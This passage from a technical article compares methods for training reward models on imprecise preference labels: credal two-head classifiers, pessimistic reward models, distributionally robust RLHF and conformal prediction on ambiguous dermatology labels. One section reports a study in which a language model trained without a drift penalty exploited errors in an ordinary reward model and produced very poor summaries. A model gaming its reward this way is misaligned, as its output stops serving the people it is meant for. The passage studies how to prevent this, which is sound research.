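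### A set of labels against one averaged label

Only one of these experiments, in Wang and Chau's *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), compares training on a set of label distributions with training on a single averaged label. Wang and Chau trained image classifiers with two output layers, or heads, on a shared network. The pessimistic head minimises its loss against the least favourable distribution in the set, and the optimistic head against the most favourable. The final prediction is the average of the two heads' predictions, and the distance between those predictions measures the model's uncertainty.

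For the ten annotators, the heads settle at 0.5 and 0.8, like the pessimistic and optimistic methods described earlier. Their average is 0.65, the same as the pignistic label. The average and the label always agree when the whole interval lies on one side of 0.5, but they can differ when it extends to both sides. Response Y from the earlier comparison, with four wins, one loss and five abstentions, has an interval from 0.4 to 0.9. The heads settle at 0.5 and 0.9, so their average is 0.70, while the pignistic label is 0.65. If everyone abstains, the optimistic head goes to 0 or 1 depending on where it started, and the average is 0.25 or 0.75.

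Wang and Chau had no data on abstentions. They started from an averaged label, kept the leading class's share as a minimum, and let the remaining probability go to any class, including the leading one. For a pair labelled 0.65, that gives an interval from 0.65 to 1. This method treats firm votes for B as if they were undecided, and it rules out a true share for A below 0.65. The averaged prediction would be about 0.83, well above both 0.65 and 5/7.

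The experiments covered everyday objects, mouse bones and plants, with several annotators per image. One baseline, Decali, adds intervals to an ordinary network after training, so its accuracy and calibration are those of the ordinary network. The table gives accuracy first and then calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, both in percent:

| Images | One network, majority label | One network, averaged label | Two heads, set of labels |
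|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10H) | 82.7 / 9.5 | 84.3 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 2.9 |
| Mouse bones (MiceBone) | 88.5 / 4.9 | 88.7 / 5.8 | 89.1 / 2.7 |
| Plants (TreeVersity) | 85.9 / 8.5 | 86.9 / 2.3 | 86.2 / 2.5 |

Replacing the majority label with the averaged one improved accuracy on all three datasets and greatly reduced calibration error on two. Replacing the averaged label with a set helped on mouse bones, made little difference on plants, and raised accuracy but worsened calibration on everyday objects.

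The sets had a clearer advantage when the models could decline to answer. Wang and Chau measured accuracy while removing more and more of the images each model was least sure about. Their method's average accuracy was between 96.7% and 97.3% on the three datasets, compared with 93.6% to 95.0% for Decali. Two other baselines each beat Wang and Chau's method on one dataset, by 0.1 percentage points.

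They also compared it with an ensemble of five networks trained on the averaged label. On everyday objects, the ensemble matched its accuracy of 87.0% but had a calibration error of 4.3%. On plants, the ensemble's accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 86.9% for a single network. An ensemble normally does at least as well as its members, so something other than the labels probably differed between the methods.

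Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit comes from making the labels more confident. Wang and Chau used a trained network's predictions as labels, after flattening them to spread the probability more evenly. With one such network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, the set method had a calibration error of 3.0%, against 9.5% for the ensemble. Without the flattening, the ensemble did better, with an error of 0.7% against 1.8% for the set method. A set that can only move probability towards the leading class works well for labels that are too cautious, but would work poorly for preferences on which people really disagree.

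All these tests score predictions against one class per image. In preference data there may be no correct response, and a developer needs to know whether the predicted share of votes for a response matches the actual share.

### Can training teach a model how wide the interval should be?

A model can't learn how wide its probability intervals should be from ordinary votes alone. Suppose it predicts an interval for the probability that A wins, and we score that interval against individual votes. If we use the value in the interval that fits each vote worst, the loss is lowest when the interval shrinks to a single point. If we use the value that fits best, the interval grows until it runs from 0 to 1, because it then contains a perfect prediction for every vote.

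Mixing the two scores doesn't solve the problem, because the width of the resulting interval depends on the weights we chose and not on how much evidence there is. With weights of 0.4 on the worst member and 0.6 on the best, five votes for A and two for B give an interval from 0.63 to 0.79, and so do five million votes for A and two million for B.

Löhr and colleagues get the width of a predicted set by counting similar examples, and the ensembles in *RewardUQ* get it from disagreement between models. In Wang and Chau's method, the width comes from the labels, because interval labels give each head a definite target. Their theory covers the accuracy of the averaged prediction, and they say a separate analysis is needed to show whether the predicted set contains the truth.

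The theory also puts a price on imprecise labels. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the averaged prediction's extra loss, compared with the best model of the same kind, is at most the sum of four terms. They cover the model's complexity, the size of the sample, imperfect optimisation, and

L × (average width of the label sets),

where L is the largest difference in loss between two outcomes. More data reduces the sampling term but not this one. For a pair of responses, L is the largest reward gap the model can produce. If that is 3 and the intervals are 0.3 wide, the term is 0.9. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee tells us nothing.

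A developer could learn an interval from preference ballots more simply by training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an annotator will choose A, choose B or leave the pair unranked. On the ten ballots, it would learn probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which are the masses. The interval, the pignistic label and the 5/7 all follow from those three numbers. The classifier could also learn which kinds of prompt make people abstain. But it wouldn't provide a reward for each response, so the developer would still have to choose how to treat the predicted abstentions.

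### Optimising against the worst case

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested whether pessimism stops a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. They first trained an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, they then generated 64 responses, picked the one with the highest reward, and adjusted the reward model to minimise

(average reward of the picks − average reward of ordinary responses) + w × (loss on the recorded comparisons).

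The first part lowers the reward of whatever the model currently ranks highest, and the second keeps the rewards consistent with the votes. The weight w sets the balance between them. The first part is a difference between rewards, so the arbitrary constant cancels out.

This penalty is a form of pessimism about limited data. Suppose the picks are always A, ordinary responses are A half the time, and w = 0.5. With five votes for A and two for B, the penalty has the same effect as moving one vote from A to B, which gives A a probability of 4/7, or 0.57. With 5,000 votes for A and 2,000 for B, the penalty still equals one vote, and A's probability is 0.714. Silent ballots have no effect in either case.

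Xu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to write summaries, and an AI judge compared its summaries with human-written ones. The model won this share of the comparisons:

| Reward model | With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the drift penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, while the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. But the best results with the two reward models were almost the same, so pessimism mostly substituted for the penalty. Combining pessimism with the penalty was worse than using either alone. The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic reward model scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with the penalty and 95.0 for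 the best alternative.

A developer who wants to be pessimistic about abstentions should therefore check how much the drift penalty already restrains the language model. Pessimism about abstentions also restrains the model, but the drift penalty applies to all unfamiliar responses, including those that annotators had no trouble judging.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, guard against a different problem, a change in the kinds of prompt that users write. Their method minimises the worst loss over all datasets within a distance ρ of the training data:

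min over r of max over D of the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where D is at most ρ away from the training data.

In each batch, the training program moves up to a fraction ρ of the weight from the comparisons the model predicts best to the one it predicts worst. With ρ = 1, the model learns only from the comparison it predicts worst.

Mandal and colleagues trained a small reward model on 400,000 comparisons. Its average score on RewardBench was 72.3 with standard training and 72.9 with ρ = 0.2, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Reasoning improved from 66.8 to 71.4, while the harder chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5. The average dropped to 61.0 with ρ = 0.4 and 46.4 with ρ = 1, so too much caution can lower the score far more than a little raises it. The robust version of DPO tolerated larger values of ρ, and its score on one set of unfamiliar prompts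 rose from 61.1 to 64.4 with ρ = 0.4.

This kind of robustness is closely linked to abstentions mathematically, because a pair's credal set extends by half its abstention rate on either side of the pignistic label. A developer could adapt the robust method by using half of each pair's abstention rate as the distance for that pair. Mandal and colleagues use one distance for the whole dataset, so their results don't show how well this would work.

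### Doctors who rank several diagnoses

The closest real example of incomplete rankings comes from dermatology. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) uses data in which several doctors ranked the plausible skin conditions for each case. They could tie conditions, and they left out the many they considered implausible. More opinions often don't settle such cases, because the image alone doesn't determine the diagnosis.

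A common way to label a case is to keep only the condition with the most support. Stutz and colleagues instead turn the doctors' lists into a single distribution. A condition in place i, level with others in a group of size g, gets 1/(i × g) points. They add up the points from all the doctors and divide by the total. Suppose one doctor puts eczema first, with psoriasis and ringworm level in second place, and another puts eczema and psoriasis level in first place:

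| Condition | First doctor | Second doctor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Psoriasis | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ringworm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |

This divides weight equally within a tie, as the pignistic rule does. The weights for first and second place are a separate convention, and they give the first doctor 1.5 points in total and the second 1. If we instead put each doctor's mass on their possible top choices, the pignistic probabilities are 0.75 for eczema, 0.25 for psoriasis and 0 for ringworm. The probability of eczema ranges from 0.5 to 1 across the credal set.

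Stutz and colleagues used these distributions to check an AI system that predicts a set of possible conditions, made up of every condition whose predicted probability is above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using cases with known labels, so that the set includes the label as often as they want. If the label is always the condition with the most support, then in the example a set containing only eczema counts as a complete success, even though the doctors put 40% of their weight on other conditions.

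When the team used majority labels to set the threshold for 72% coverage, the sets fell short by an average of 10%, measured against the doctors' combined opinions. The team proposed drawing random labels from each case's distribution and setting the threshold on those instead, which closed the gap. In the example, ten draws would give about six labels of eczema, three of psoriasis and one of ringworm.

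The coverage guarantee is weaker if the developer draws more than one label per case. With a target of 72%, the guaranteed coverage is only 44%, although measured coverage stayed close to the target in tests on artificial data. A second version of the method sets aside some of the cases for a correction, which restores nearly the full guarantee.

This result is good evidence for keeping disagreement in the labels. The comparison is between an averaged label and a majority label, so it doesn't show whether a credal set would do better than the average. To keep the average itself uncertain, Stutz and colleagues suggest resampling the doctors and recalculating the average each time. This captures the uncertainty from having few doctors but not the uncertainty from their ties, because every resample divides each tie equally again.

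Reward-model benchmarks that score only the majority's choice could hide the same problem. If the ten annotators' pair is labelled "A better" in a test set, a reward model that gives A a probability of 0.99 scores well, even though between 20% and 50% of the annotators may prefer B.

### The cost of caution

For a single pair, using an interval adds almost no computation. The worst label is always at one end of the interval, so the program only has to compare the loss at the two ends. Wang and Chau's version for many classes requires one pass through the classes and a second output layer. Löhr and colleagues' method requires only one pass through the network for each prediction, plus a comparison with stored training examples. An ensemble of five full networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

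Some of these methods require too much computation to be practical at scale. *RewardUQ* tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for ensembles that adapt the whole language model and for the method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Pessimistic training required Xu and colleagues to generate 64 responses per prompt. They left out a related method, which originally used 8,192 responses per prompt, because they lacked the compute to run it properly.

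Mandal and colleagues prove upper limits on the training steps and examples that robust training needs to reach a given accuracy. Under these limits, halving the error of a simple linear reward model takes about four times as many steps, each with about four times as many comparisons, so the total number of comparisons rises roughly 16-fold. Halving the error when training the language model takes few extra steps, but each step needs about 16 times as many examples. The experiments used ordinary batch sizes.

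### What a direct test would need

A developer could test pignistic labels by hiding some of the comparisons in a dataset of complete rankings and training the same reward model in three ways. One version would label the hidden pairs 0.5, another would leave them out, and a third would use two heads to learn an interval. The developer could then check which version came closest to the hidden comparisons.

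The way the developer hides comparisons could decide the result in advance. Hiding them at random favours the method that leaves missing comparisons out. For the ten annotators, hiding votes for B nearly twice as often as votes for A would favour the pignistic label. An artificial test can show how much worse each method performs when its assumption fails, but the only way to learn which assumption is more accurate is to collect real abstentions and then ask the same people a second question.

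A benchmark that checks only which response scores higher can't distinguish labels of 0.65 and 5/7 on a single pair, because both favour A. A test that could would have to compare the predicted shares with new votes, and then compare the language models trained on each set of rewards.
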